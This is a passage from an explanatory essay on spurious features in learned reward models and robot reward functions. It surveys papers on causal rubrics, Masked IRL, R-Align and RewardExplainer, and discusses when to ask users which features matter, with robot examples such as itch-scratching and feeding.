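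In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a language model named qualities that a chatbot's answer should have, such as factual accuracy, and rewrote answers to make them better or worse in one respect. These rewrites taught a reward model to value those qualities. The researchers also matched pairs of existing answers with an unrelated question and labeled each pair a tie, since neither answer was useful. The ties discouraged the reward model from preferring an answer just because it was longer or better formatted, and nobody had to list such spurious features. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose by up to 5.4 percentage points.

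In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model reads an instruction and a demonstration and marks which parts of the situation are irrelevant. The method then trains the robot's reward function to ignore those parts. If the language model marks something the user cares about, training will teach the reward function to ignore it, which is more harmful than responding to something irrelevant.

Reward models that write out their reasons are not necessarily safer. *R-Align* (2026) describes "spurious correctness", in which such a model chooses the right answer but gives unsound reasons for it. Checking only the model's choices would not reveal this, much as measuring accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal the problem with the spinning arm.

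Merker and colleagues did train on answers from real people, but the robot told the 12 participants which feature to attend to. The evidence that stated reasons can overcome a strong spurious feature therefore comes mainly from simulation. The studies with lay users have been small or have given participants the candidate features.

### What to measure and what to ask

Since a program can often measure which features are behavior-relevant, it makes sense to ask the user only which of those are task-relevant.

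Suppose a robot observes 40 features and a program finds that only five affect its behavior. An owner who judges features with 79 percent accuracy would make about eight mistakes if asked about all 40, but only about one if asked about the five.

This procedure would find spurious features but not features the robot wrongly ignores. If a robot carries full and empty mugs at the same speed, editing the fullness doesn't change its behavior, so fullness would never prompt a question. Merker and colleagues' method addresses part of this gap. It uses people's earlier teaching to work out which features they taught poorly and direct questions to those. In simulations with few questions, it did up to 30.8 percent better than a standard way of choosing questions.

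Measurement also requires editing one feature at a time. Peng and colleagues could easily swap the colors of two mushrooms, but they note that it would be hard to swap the toxicity of two texts. Rewriting an answer to make it clearer, for example, may also make it longer. Outside a simulator, repeated trials may also break too many objects, such as mugs.

Some preferences may not break down into features. Peng and colleagues mention someone who prefers footballs to basketballs without caring about their bounciness, color or size. Asking this person which feature mattered would force them to give a misleading answer.

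Someone also has to name a feature before a program can edit it or include it in a question. In Tien and colleagues' itch-scratching task, the reward model received all the necessary measurements, such as the force and position of the arm, but could not combine them to detect a successful scratch. More data and a larger network did not help. The robot did much better once the researchers added a feature for whether it had scratched the itch.

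Users or language models might supply such feature names. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets users add missing features by correcting the robot in words, then uses demonstrations to learn how much each feature matters. *RewardExplainer* (2026) prompts a language model for features that might explain why a reward model preferred one text to another, such as unnecessary length or a confident tone. The prompt asks for features that a small edit could add or remove. It also asks for an explanation of the preference, not a judgment of which text is better, which keeps behavior-relevance separate from task-relevance.

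Even correct answers about every feature may not be enough to correct an agent's behavior. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the robot's behavior depended on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, as it should. But in training the spoon had nearly always approached from the front, and the reward model learned that moving further in the same direction was always better. The robot therefore sometimes moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. If asked whether the spoon's position should matter, a user would correctly say yes, but that answer would not change the robot's behavior. Someone would have to see the robot make this mistake and say that it was wrong.
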